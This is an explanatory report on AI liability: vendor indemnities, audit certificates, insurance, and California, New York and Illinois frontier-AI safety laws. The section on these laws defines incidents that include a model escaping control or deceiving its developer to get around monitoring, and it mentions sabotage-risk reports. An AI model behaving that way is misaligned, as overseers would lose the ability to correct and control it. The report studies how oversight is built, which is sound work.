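But every exclusion weakens this incentive. If half the customers couldn't prove that they had met the conditions, the vendor would expect to pay only $10 million, and the better filter would save it $5 million. The same amount of copying would occur, but customers would bear half the cost. A vendor could also save money by writing stricter conditions instead of improving the filter. Google's terms may have moved a little in this direction. What appears to be an earlier version, in Law Insider's *Generated Output Clause Samples*,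 denied cover to customers who disregarded, disabled or circumvented a filter, but didn't mention modifying one.

Microsoft's conditions seem fair, since setting a filter and adding an instruction take little effort and a serious customer should test its product anyway. But some customers who did the work won't qualify because they didn't keep evidence of it. OpenAI's and Adobe's exclusions for combined output are harder to justify as safety measures, since combining a picture with a headline doesn't make the model more likely to copy.

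The age of Microsoft's code index is evidence against the indemnity having a strong effect on the filter's performance. If the company expected to pay large indemnities for copied code, it would have good reason to keep the index up to date. The simplest explanation may be that customers so rarely face claims that a better index would save Microsoft little. Other explanations are possible, such as a separate, newer index for GitHub Copilot, which has its own filter.

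The conditions may do more to prevent harms that the indemnity doesn't cover than to prevent copyright infringement. Microsoft's first condition applies to content filters and safety systems in general, so a customer that turned off a filter for violent content might lose its copyright cover. The required jailbreak filter also blocks attempts to obtain dangerous instructions or reveal private data.

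### Payouts and buyers

No vendor appears to have publicly reported a payment under one of these indemnities. This may be because the filters work, but rights holders may also prefer to sue vendors, or vendors may have settled claims confidentially. The lack of known payments therefore isn't good evidence that the filters prevent much copying.

Vendors' announcements and marketing also suggest that they think buyers want legal cover. Adobe, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all announced indemnities for output within about seven months in 2023. SAMexpert describes Microsoft's commitment as a selling point for businesses. In Adobe's marketing, Dana Rao, then its general counsel, said the company could indemnify Firefly's output "because we know where we got it."

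That explanation suggests another way legal cover could improve performance. A vendor that has licensed its training data can promise more, which may be why Adobe's Firefly terms don't depend on a filter. But Bloomberg reported in April 2024 that about 5% of Firefly's training images were AI-generated, including some from Midjourney, so buyers couldn't treat the indemnity as proof of clean data.

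None of this shows how many buyers choose a model because of its indemnity. Since the leading vendors all offer one, it may have become a minimum requirement that buyers check for without comparing the exclusions. Adobe's sales data could provide better evidence. According to a customer FAQ from Adobe (2023), Firefly's indemnity applied only to customers who had bought the appropriate entitlement, so the share who bought it and the price they paid would show how much customers valued the cover.

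### Harms that vendors leave to the customer

The standard indemnities mostly cover only intellectual property claims. If a company uses one of these models to screen job applicants and the model discriminates, the indemnity doesn't cover the applicants' claims. It also doesn't cover claims over wrong advice. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares, rejecting the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

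Anthropic's terms protect customers much more against copyright claims than against other claims. A customer must check whether outputs are accurate and suitable for its purpose, and Anthropic doesn't guarantee that they are. Anthropic limits its general liability to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months, but this cap doesn't apply to the copyright indemnity. Suppose a customer pays $200,000 a year and loses a case that costs $2 million. Anthropic would pay all of it if the case was about copyright and met the indemnity's conditions, but in a discrimination case the customer would pay at least $1.8 million, and probably the full amount.

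For physical harm, the customer indemnifies Microsoft instead. A customer that uses Microsoft's online services where a failure could cause death, serious injury, or physical or environmental damage does so at its own risk. If someone sues over such a use, the customer must pay Microsoft's costs without limit, even if the claim is that Microsoft designed the service negligently.

Vendors similarly limit their responsibility for AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as produce text. Google makes customers solely responsible for what agents do and excludes agents' actions from "Generated Output", so the output indemnity doesn't cover them. OpenAI makes users responsible for its agents' actions, including purchases. As customers hand more work to agents, the indemnities will cover a smaller share of what can go wrong.

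Vendors have some good reasons to cover copyright claims and not discrimination claims. They choose the training data and build the copyright filter, but whether a hiring tool discriminates also depends on how the employer uses it. If a vendor promised to pay for all discrimination claims, employers would have less reason to be careful. Copyright indemnities are also cheap to offer as long as rights holders rarely sue customers, whereas rejected applicants would normally sue the employer, which is the vendor's customer.

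Attaching conditions to an indemnity could solve part of the problem, as it does for copyright. A hiring vendor could promise to pay discrimination claims if the employer kept bias monitoring on, shared its selection data and used an agreed cutoff. The vendor would then lose money when its tool disadvantaged real applicants, and would have the data to find out why. But this promise could be expensive, because about one in ten of the pymetrics positions that researchers could test had adverse impact against Black applicants. A vendor that expected similar results would have to charge a high price or fix its models first.

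## Certificates and insurance for AI systems

Vendors rarely promise to pay when a model discriminates or gives bad advice, so a deployer worried about such claims needs other protection. It can ask the vendor for a certificate showing that an outside assessor has examined part of the vendor's work, or it can buy insurance. An assessor usually keeps its fee if harm occurs later, but an insurer may have to pay for the harm.

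### What the certificates attest

| | What the assessor examines | Who assesses | What the vendor gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | The company's security controls | An accounting firm | A report with an opinion |
| ISO 42001 | How the company manages its AI work | A certification body | A certificate |
| AIUC-1 | The controls on an AI agent, and how it behaves in tests | An outside auditor | A certificate and a report |

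American buyers of business software usually ask vendors for a SOC 2 report. An accountant examines the controls a company describes, such as encrypted laptops or limits on who can see customer data. A Type I report covers the design of the controls on one date, and a Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period of months. The company largely chooses its own controls, so two vendors with clean reports may protect data quite differently. A SOC 2 report is not a certification, though many vendors advertise it as one, according to a Journal of Accountancy podcast. It also doesn't test AI, so a hiring vendor could have excellent security and still sell a tool that ranks women lower.

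ISO 42001 is an international standard for AI from 2023. An assessor checks that the company has assigned responsibilities, assessed risks and set up a process for reviewing its own work. The standard sets no maximum error rate or disparity, so a company can qualify with a well-managed product that performs badly.

AIUC-1 comes closer to testing performance. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that launched publicly in July 2025, created it for AI agents. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, assessors test the agent for problems such as data leaks, unsafe tool use and harmful outputs before an independent auditor reviews the evidence. But a vendor can meet some of the safety requirements with documents alone, and the results apply only to the version and tools the assessors tested.

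In all three cases, the vendor normally chooses and pays the assessor. Credit-rating agencies had a similar arrangement before the 2008 financial crisis, when the banks that issued mortgage securities paid for the ratings. An assessor known for strictness may lose customers to a more lenient one, unless buyers care which firm signed the report.

Vendors' advertising suggests that many buyers just want to see a report. Scytale, a compliance software company, put up billboards in New York telling startups that a prospect had just asked for SOC 2 and they didn't have it (Constantin, 2026, *While tech week talks AI*). According to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, certified companies get a badge they can use in sales material. Clarence Chio, who runs the vendor-vetting company Coverbase, writes that once a vendor hands over its SOC 2 report, "everyone breathes a little easier and moves on."

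Buyers can have good reasons to rely on an accountant's certificate. A large company may have thousands of suppliers and can't inspect them all, and hiring a competent accountant is cheaper than sending its own engineers. But the certificate only reduces harm if the accountant properly examined the supplier.

### The Delve allegations

Delve, a startup that investors had valued at $300 million, sells software that helps companies prepare for SOC 2 and similar audits. In March 2026, a former customer writing as DeepDelver published *Delve*, a post accusing the company of faking that work. The post alleged that Delve supplied invented evidence, wrote the auditors' conclusions itself and sent customers to audit firms that signed whatever they received.

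The evidence came mainly from a leaked spreadsheet that linked to hundreds of draft reports. Of 494 SOC 2 reports, 493 contained the same sentence about security software. All 259 Type II reports stated that the auditor couldn't test the response to security incidents "because there no security incidents reported", each with the same word missing. They also all stated that the company had made no significant changes to key staff. Some drafts contained the auditor's verdict before the customer had described its business.

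Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* denied all this. It said that Delve provides only software and draft reports, and that independent, licensed auditors test the controls and issue the final versions. It attributed the similar wording to standard sets of controls, and described the pre-filled board minutes as templates for customers to edit. The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) reports that the founders called the posts a smear campaign and that the startup accelerator Y Combinator had removed Delve from its directory. TechInformed reports that Delve offered customers free repeat audits and penetration tests, in which hired hackers try to break in.

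No court or regulator appears to have ruled publicly on the allegations. The leaked files were drafts, so they can't show what the auditors did afterwards. Delve's explanation accounts for identical lists of controls much better than for identical results, since it is hard to believe that 259 companies all went months without a significant staffing change. But DeepDelver is anonymous, was an unhappy customer, and admits to adopting policies that misdescribed the company's own security.

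According to DeepDelver, quite a few large corporate buyers ticked a box without ever looking at the report. Others questioned the claims and asked for documents such as the penetration test, which the company had never had done. It lost several deals when it couldn't answer. If this one company's experience is typical, some buyers want a document for their files, while others want to know whether their data will be safe.

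A buyer that read its vendor's report could still have missed the problem, because SOC 2 reports are confidential and a buyer would rarely have had two of Delve's to compare. But a careful reader could have found some clues in a single report. For example, every Type II report listed cyber insurance as a control, yet the conclusion beside it was about whether any incidents had occurred, not whether the company had a policy.

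LiteLLM, whose software connects companies to AI models, was a Delve customer. It had advertised SOC 2 and ISO 27001, a security standard, when malware got into its product in March. The incident isn't evidence for the allegations, because this can happen to a company with a clean report. In *LiteLLM + Vanta*, Dholakia announced that the company would recertify through Vanta, another compliance platform, and look for independent auditors. LiteLLM later told customers where their security teams could get the new report, in *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available*. A company would do this whether it wanted better security or its customers only wanted a report with a different name on it.

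The Delve allegations may make buyers more careful. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies that relied on flawed certifications may themselves be liable. The Journal of Accountancy reports that the accounting profession also plans closer scrutiny of firms that do SOC 2 work. Experts will recheck some of the reviews that accountants do of each other.

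### Insurers start to exclude AI

Until recently, many companies had insurance for AI losses without asking for it. Ordinary liability policies didn't mention AI, so an insurer might have to pay if, say, a company's chatbot libeled someone. In *Arising Out of AI?*, Lyons (2026) calls this "silent AI" and compares it to the early years of hacking, when insurers found they were covering losses they had never priced.

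In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, describes what each removes from a general liability policy:

- CG 40 47 removes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes libel.
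- CG 40 48 removes only personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 removes bodily injury and property damage from the part of the policy that covers products and completed work.

Each exclusion applies to harm "arising out of" generative AI, a phrase that could be read broadly. If a machine injures a worker who followed a manual that a chatbot helped write, the insurer could argue that the injury arose out of AI. The exclusions matter less for hiring tools, because general liability policies usually already leave out employment discrimination and employers buy separate cover for it.

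It isn't clear how many policies now contain these exclusions. A lawyer told Jergler that more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use them, but insurers that get permission might not use them. Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, reported in September that most insurers' policies still did not mention AI. Cyber insurers have mostly clarified their wording rather than excluded AI, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026). Erin Kenneally told Hinton (2026), in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*, that insurers are excluding AI from policies faster than they are adding coverage for it. She founded a company that sells underwriters evidence about AI risk, so she benefits if they think they need it.

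### The new policies and their tests

Other insurers have started selling cover specifically for AI. Munich Re, a large German insurer, has done so since 2018, and Armilla and AXA XL now compete with it. Their policies can cover false outputs, intellectual property claims, or a model that performs worse than promised. Under a policy that Armilla launched in 2025 with insurers at Lloyd's of London, a customer might collect if a chatbot's share of correct answers fell from 95% to 85%. In February 2026, ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, became the first company with a policy backed by AIUC-1, according to AgentInsured's *AIUC-1 and the ElevenLabs milestone*. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) describes Harbor, a startup that plans to monitor a company's agents, block bad actions and insure the remaining risk.

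Insurers usually want evidence before they sell a policy. Some test the model, while others ask for documents. Zorz (2026), in *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?*, mentions records of bias tests and rules for human oversight. David Halbreich, the lawyer Zorz interviewed, warns that an insurer can later use statements in a company's application to deny a claim.

International Control Services, an Illinois manufacturer, told its cyber insurer, Travelers, that it used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. After a ransomware attack in 2022, Travelers sued to cancel the policy, alleging that the company used it only for its firewall, and the two sides agreed to cancel the policy. A company that copied inaccurate answers from a compliance platform into an insurance application could lose its cover in the same way.

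### Does an insurer want performance?

AIUC co-founder Rune Kvist told Fortune (2025) that insurance "creates financial incentives to reduce the risk." An insurer that has promised to pay for an agent's mistakes should want fewer of them, and it gains little from a misleading certificate. It also sees claims from many customers, so it can learn which precautions work and charge less to companies that take them.

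Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki (2021), in *Algorithmic Insurance*, work out how this could improve a medical AI. A model that reads mammograms gives each scan a probability of cancer, and the hospital or vendor chooses the threshold at which the model flags a scan. Malpractice payments for a missed breast cancer average nearly $1 million per litigated case, while a false alarm costs about $1,200 in further tests. Suppose one missed cancer in ten leads to such a payment, so that the average miss costs $100,000. It then pays to flag a scan when

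chance of cancer × $100,000 > chance of no cancer × $1,200

which is true above about 1.2%. A vendor that only wanted the most correct answers would set the threshold at 50%.

Insurers worry most about very bad years, so Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki choose the threshold that minimizes the average loss in the worst outcomes. In their case study, thresholds that maximize accuracy make that loss 77% higher in routine screening and 297% higher when doctors already have a reason to test. They propose an insurance contract that requires the safer threshold. Vendors with the worst thresholds would gain most from the contract. Some vendors whose thresholds were already closer to the safer one would lose from a strict requirement.

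The result depends on the insurer being able to observe and enforce the threshold, and it treats legal costs as the measure of harm. Few patients sue over a false alarm, even though it can cause a frightening month and an unnecessary biopsy. An insurer may therefore push a model towards too many false alarms, much as copyright law pushes platforms to remove lawful videos.

This points to a weakness in the argument for insurers. A liability insurer takes over the deployer's expected legal cost, so it can save as much from a better legal defense as from less discrimination, like the employer in the first hiring example. It can also save money by denying claims, as Travelers did. An insurer has more reason to care about performance when it covers the customer's own losses, such as the cost of a failed system, because it then pays whether or not anyone sues.

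AIUC also has less at stake than Kvist's argument implies. According to Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained*, AIUC earns commission on policies that a partner insurer sells, and part of that commission depends on claims. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a policy costs $100,000 and AIUC receives $20,000 plus 10% of whatever remains of the other $80,000 after claims. It earns $28,000 in a year without claims. If the agent causes a $5 million loss, AIUC loses its $8,000 bonus, and the partner loses nearly $5 million. A bad record could still end the partnership, so AIUC has a real incentive to avoid losses, but a much weaker one than its partner has.

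### The record of cyber insurance

Cyber insurance should be a favorable case. Insurers have sold it for more than two decades, and Claims Journal reports that the largest part of a claim is commonly the customer's own lost business, which the insurer pays for without anyone having to sue.

For most of that time, insurers asked little of their customers. In *Content Analysis of Cyber Insurance Policies* (2019), Sasha Romanosky and colleagues read the policies, questionnaires and price formulas that US insurers had filed with state regulators. Prices depended heavily on the customer's size and industry, and the simplest formulas left out security. In *Does Insurance Have a Future in Governing Cybersecurity?* (2020), Daniel Woods and Tyler Moore found little sign that insurers had improved customers' security before an attack. Competition was one reason, since a company that disliked one insurer's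 demands could buy from another.

After heavy ransomware losses in 2020 and 2021, many insurers began refusing to cover companies that lacked multi-factor authentication or secure backups. Claims on US standalone cyber policies then fell from roughly two-thirds of premiums in 2021 to a little over 40% in 2022, which looks like a success for the new requirements.

But insurers also raised their prices steeply. If claims stay at $66 million while premiums rise from $100 million to $150 million, the ratio of claims to premiums falls from 66% to 44% even if no attacks are prevented. Insurers had also reduced what they would pay for ransomware, and attacks declined temporarily in 2022 for other reasons, possibly including the war in Ukraine. We therefore can't tell from the ratio how much the security requirements helped.

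It is more useful to compare individual companies. In 2023, the insurance broker Marsh McLennan matched customers' answers to security questionnaires with their later claims. Companies that had hardened their systems, for example by switching off functions they didn't need, were almost six times less likely to have an incident. Those with thorough multi-factor authentication were only about 1.4 times less likely, although it was one of insurers' main demands. Microsoft researchers estimated in the same year that multi-factor authentication cuts the risk to an individual account by about 99%. Both findings could be right, because an attacker needs only one unprotected way into a company. Neither finding measures what insurers achieved, because well-run companies are more likely both to harden their systems and to avoid attacks, and many would have taken these precautions anyway.

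Insurance has also made it harder to learn from cyberattacks. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), by Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods, draws on interviews with more than 60 people who deal with breaches. Insurers often send a customer to a lawyer first, and the lawyer hires the investigators so that their findings stay confidential in court. Some lawyers tell investigators not to write a report or recommend fixes, because a plaintiff might obtain the document. This improves the customer's legal defense but leaves the customer with less help preventing the next attack, and even the insurer may not learn what went wrong.

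Insurers probably got many companies to adopt basic precautions sooner, because companies that wanted a policy in 2022 often had to. No one knows how many attacks this prevented.

### Anesthesia in the 1980s

People who think liability can make a profession safer often cite anesthesia. By the early 1980s, anesthesiologists were paying some of the highest malpractice premiums in American medicine. At Harvard's teaching hospitals, they were about 3% of the insured doctors but accounted for about 12% of malpractice payments. Many of the worst cases involved healthy patients who stopped getting enough oxygen while nobody noticed.

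The hospitals' own insurer encouraged the anesthesia department to look into this, and in 1985 the department adopted minimum standards for monitoring. Among other things, someone had to stay with the patient throughout, check blood pressure and heart rate at least every five minutes, and use an alarm that sounded if the breathing tube came loose. The American Society of Anesthesiologists adopted national standards in 1986 and required pulse oximeters, the finger clips that measure oxygen in the blood, from 1990. Some insurers offered discounts to anesthesiologists who agreed to use the new monitors.

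In 1989, John Eichhorn, who had led the work on the Harvard standards, published a count of serious accidents before and after the standards. It included only accidents caused solely by anesthesia in healthy or nearly healthy patients at nine Harvard hospitals.

| Period | Patients | Serious accidents | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1976 to June 1985 | 757,000 | 10 | 5 |
| July 1985 to June 1988 | 244,000 | 1 | 0 |

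The rate fell from one accident in 75,700 patients to one in 244,000. The later period had one accident, and at the old rate we would expect about three. If the standards had made no difference and the 11 accidents had fallen at random across the million patients, there would still be about a 21% chance of one or none in the later period. Training, drugs and equipment were also improving during this time.

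Jakob Moller and colleagues avoided that last problem by randomly assigning 20,802 surgical patients in Denmark to have a pulse oximeter or not, and published the results in 1993. Staff with oximeters diagnosed low blood oxygen about 19 times as often, and fewer of their patients showed signs that the heart was short of oxygen. But 10% of patients with oximeters had complications after surgery, compared with 9.4% of those without, and similar numbers in each group died in hospital. A Cochrane review (Pedersen and colleagues, 2014) combined this trial with several much smaller ones and found no evidence that oximeters improved patients' outcomes.

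These results conflict less than they seem to. Each half of the trial had about 10,400 patients. At Harvard's earlier rate of one death in 151,400, we would expect 0.07 anesthesia deaths in the half without oximeters. Even if oximeters prevented every such death, the trial would almost certainly not have shown it. The Danish patients included sicker people, who are at greater risk from anesthesia, but most deaths after surgery have other causes, and these would hide a small improvement. A trial would need about 14 million patients to have an 80% chance of detecting that a precaution had halved Harvard's death rate.

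The trial is good evidence that oximeters don't prevent a large share of all deaths or complications after surgery, but it is nearly useless for judging whether they prevent rare disasters. Eichhorn counted the right kind of accident, but there were too few to judge by. The count also didn't test oximeters, which the 1985 Harvard standards allowed but didn't require.

Malpractice claims are another source of evidence, also an imperfect one. John Tinker and colleagues (1989) had anesthesiologists review 1,175 closed claims, and the reviewers judged that better monitoring could have prevented about 31% of the injuries. But they knew how each case had ended, which makes any accident look easier to prevent. Frederick Cheney and colleagues (2006) later found that the share of claims involving death or brain damage fell from 1975 to 2000, but that the decline seemed unrelated to the spread of oximeters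 and carbon dioxide monitors.

The monitors probably prevented some deaths, because they give doctors time to act when a patient lacks oxygen. In a survey of anesthesiologists at the Danish trial's hospitals, 18% said an oximeter had helped them avoid a serious event. But the anesthesia case is weaker evidence than its fame suggests, because nobody has measured how many deaths the standards prevented.

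The anesthesia case is better evidence that insurers can spread a precaution, though they had help. Anesthesiologists had been studying their own mistakes since the 1970s, and a 1982 television program on anesthesia deaths had alarmed the public. Harvard's insurer later cut anesthesiologists' premiums, which we would expect if patients were safer, but also if a record of careful monitoring made doctors easier to defend in court.

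### What insurers lack for AI

Harvard's insurer could read years of claims and see that many of the worst injuries had the same cause, but AI insurers have few claims to study. Suppose an insurer covers 300 agents for a year and receives no claims. The chance of a claim could still be 1% per agent, because 300 agents with that risk would have a claim-free year about 5% of the time. If a claim costs $2 million, the fair price for one agent could be anything from almost nothing to $20,000 a year. An insurer that can't tell good agents from bad ones can't offer a well-founded discount for safety, so it may ask for certificates instead.

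Many AI claims may also arrive at once. Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 1% chance per year of a $1 million claim. If their failures are independent, the insurer expects to pay $10 million a year and will rarely pay more than $20 million. If they all use the same model and it fails for all of them at once, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. The average is the same, but few insurers could survive the bad year. Lyons gives the example of an AI inspection system that passes an entire defective production run, turning one error into thousands of claims. This may be why some cyber insurers are discussing exclusions for failures of a widely used model, while still wanting to cover ordinary AI losses. Under such exclusions, customers would have no cover for the largest accidents, and insurers would have no financial reason to help prevent them.

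AI products also change quickly. An oximeter works the same way from one month to the next, but a vendor may replace an agent's model within months, and the customer can connect the agent to new tools in an afternoon. Earlier test results may then no longer apply. Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki suggest shorter contracts for models that deteriorate. The insurer would renew when the added risk of waiting exceeds the cost of another review. Their model assumes that performance declines predictably, which fits poorly when an agent's risk changes suddenly, such as when it gains access to a company's bank account.

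Continuous monitoring of the kind Harbor plans could help with both the shortage of data and the frequent changes to products. An insurer that sees every blocked action wouldn't have to wait for lawsuits to learn which agents are dangerous, but it would still need to know whether blocked actions predict expensive accidents. Similarly, the Danish oximeters found 19 times as many cases of low oxygen, but a trial of 20,802 patients was too small to show whether finding them saved lives.

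## Published safety frameworks under California, New York and Illinois law

Insurers learn from claims, so they know least about very rare, very large accidents. California, New York and Illinois address these accidents differently, by requiring the companies that build the most capable AI models to publish their plans for preventing a catastrophe. The states can penalize a company that breaks its own plan.

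Such a plan is called a frontier safety framework. It usually lists dangerous abilities that the company tests for, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and the safeguards it will add if a model has those abilities. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have since adopted something similar. No US law required a framework until California's took effect in January 2026.

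### What the three laws require

The three laws share most of their wording. They apply to frontier models, defined as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and their main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They target catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm must result from the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The laws therefore don't cover harms such as unfair rejections by a hiring tool, even if they affect a very large number of people.

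California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large developer to write, implement, comply with and publish a framework covering ten subjects. These include how the company decides that a model is dangerous, what it does about the danger, how it protects the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and how it handles risks from models it uses only internally. The company chooses its own thresholds and safeguards. If it makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

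Before releasing a model, a large developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It sends the state confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, closely follows California's law but requires a company to describe its approach "in detail". A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can also add reporting requirements. Illinois followed with SB 315, which passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

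| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework required from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty for breaking the framework | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
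| Who can seek the penalty | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |

A critical safety incident can be much smaller than a catastrophe. A loss of control that injures one person counts. So does a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test and materially raises the risk of catastrophe. But the theft of a model's weights counts only if it leads to death or injury. Until then, a company has no duty under these provisions to report the theft, even if a foreign government stole its most dangerous model.

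California's legislators weakened SB 53 before passing it. According to a committee analysis from the California State Assembly, they dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million to address opponents' concerns. Another analysis, from the California Legislature, lists a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and a new exemption for false statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith. Contractors lost their whistleblower protection, but employees who work on catastrophic risks kept theirs and can give the attorney general evidence that the company would not publish.

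### The Illinois audit

Illinois is the only one of the three states to require the audits that California gave up, as Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) both emphasize. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor must have access to experts in frontier model safety. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer can't make the fee depend on the result. The auditor can read the unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the law, but the developer can require it to read them on site and can restrict note-taking.

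The auditor's report must state whether the developer substantially complied, describe any material deviations, and assess the company's internal controls. The developer then has 30 days to publish the report. It can redact trade secrets and security details first, and state officials are entitled only to the redacted copy.

The audit checks whether a company followed the law and its own framework, but not whether the framework is any good. A company that promised a single weak test and ran it could pass. ISO 42001 certification has the same limitation. The audit could still be valuable where a company makes specific promises in its framework, because outsiders can rarely tell from a published summary whether it kept them. However, the company chooses and pays the auditor, as vendors usually do for SOC 2 reports.

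### The European code

The EU asks more of developers than these states do. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has a chapter on safety and security for models that pose systemic risks. The AI Act presumes that a model poses such risks if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Signing is voluntary, but it gives a company a recognized way to show that it meets its duties under the act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed, while Meta refused.

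Signatories write a framework, as in the US, but they must also define an acceptable level of risk and not go ahead with a model that exceeds it. They must consider four risks in particular: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. They also normally need independent evaluators. They must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, and the theft of model weights counts even if nobody is hurt.

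Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's duties on general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with $20 billion in revenue could be fined up to $600 million. Companies can be fined for failing to assess and reduce systemic risks, so a weak framework could be evidence of a violation. In California, New York and Illinois, a company that follows its own framework is mostly safe from penalties, even if the framework is weak.

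### The incentive to promise less

Suppose one company promises to give outside testers four weeks with every new model before release. Another promises to "consider external testing where appropriate". If the first gives its testers three weeks and the second doesn't hire any, only the first has broken its framework, although it did more to protect the public.

The first company might expect to miss its own deadline for one release in five. If there is a 50% chance that the state would discover this and win the maximum first penalty, the promise has an expected cost of

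0.20 × 0.50 × $1 million = $100,000

per release. The vaguer wording costs nothing. An audit that raised the chance of discovery to 90% would raise the expected cost to $180,000. The company would then have more reason to keep the promise, but also more reason not to make it.

These sums are tiny for companies of this size. Even a large developer with the minimum revenue of $500 million a year takes in $1 million in less than a day. If waiting for its testers would cost a company a week's sales, it would save money by breaking the promise and paying the penalty.

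All three laws leave a company's other legal duties in place, so people injured by a model could cite a broken promise in the company's framework in a negligence case. A lawyer might worry more about these lawsuits than about penalties under the three laws, because the damages could be far larger. A company that had followed its framework could cite it as evidence of care. The framework then works as legal cover, and it is most reliable if the company promises only what it is sure to do.

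The laws limit this in a few ways. A company can be penalized if its framework doesn't cover the required subjects, and New York's requirement for detail should make vagueness riskier there. A company that weakens its framework must also publicly explain why, which could embarrass it in front of customers, employees and legislators.

### How the companies' frameworks changed

If the penalties led companies to promise less, we would expect them to loosen their frameworks around the time SB 53 became law, in September 2025. The main changes at three companies were:

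| Date | Company | Change | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic | Extended the interval between tests from three months to six | Avoiding rushed tests |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Stopped tracking persuasion in its framework; allowed for weaker safeguards if a rival released a similarly dangerous model | Focusing on the risks that matter most; responding to changes in the wider risk |
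| May 2025 | Anthropic | Excluded more kinds of insider from the threats its security standard covers | A "minor revision" |
| September 2025, a week before SB 53 | Google DeepMind | Added harmful manipulation | Lessons from earlier versions and new research |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Dropped its commitment to pause; added regular risk reports | Rivals had not made matching commitments |
| May 2026 | OpenAI | Published a separate framework for its legal duties | Showing how its practices fit the new laws |

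Companies were already loosening their safety promises before any state could penalize them for breaking one. Anthropic's version history (2026) records that the company finished one round of tests three days late before it lengthened the interval between rounds. Anthropic also narrowed its security standard in the same month that it first had to apply that standard to a model. Google DeepMind said in February 2025 that whether it followed its own protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

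OpenAI's change was smaller than it first appeared. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had previously ruled out releasing any model with more than a "medium" risk, and would now consider releasing "high risk" models with appropriate safeguards. But the old rule measured risk after safeguards were added, while the new one classified models by their abilities before safeguards, so the same model could be "medium" under the old rule and "high" under the new one. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) described the new safeguard requirements as stronger. The provision about rivals did loosen the rules, although OpenAI promised to announce any use of it and to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

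This timing doesn't rule out a legal motive. California's legislature had passed a stricter safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024 before the governor vetoed it, so companies could see that their promises might become enforceable. But competition and the difficulty of keeping the promises explain the early changes at least as well.

### Anthropic's third version

Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its safety policy was the largest change, and came less than two months after SB 53 took effect. It removed an implied commitment to stop developing or deploying a model if Anthropic couldn't keep the risks acceptably low. It also turned some planned safeguards, such as security strong enough to stop a government from stealing the model weights, into recommendations for the whole industry.

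Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons: tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and a single company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. It wrote that it could have defined the future requirements to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

Williams and Freund describe another reason, similar to the incentive problem in the laws. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had reached a threshold could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause, so Anthropic had a reason not to do so. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic had announced that its newest model did not cross the policy's threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that crossing it was becoming hard to rule out. The new policy replaced that threshold with a higher one. Anthropic had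 still published a report on the model's risk of sabotage, so it did not use its judgment about the threshold to avoid the work altogether.

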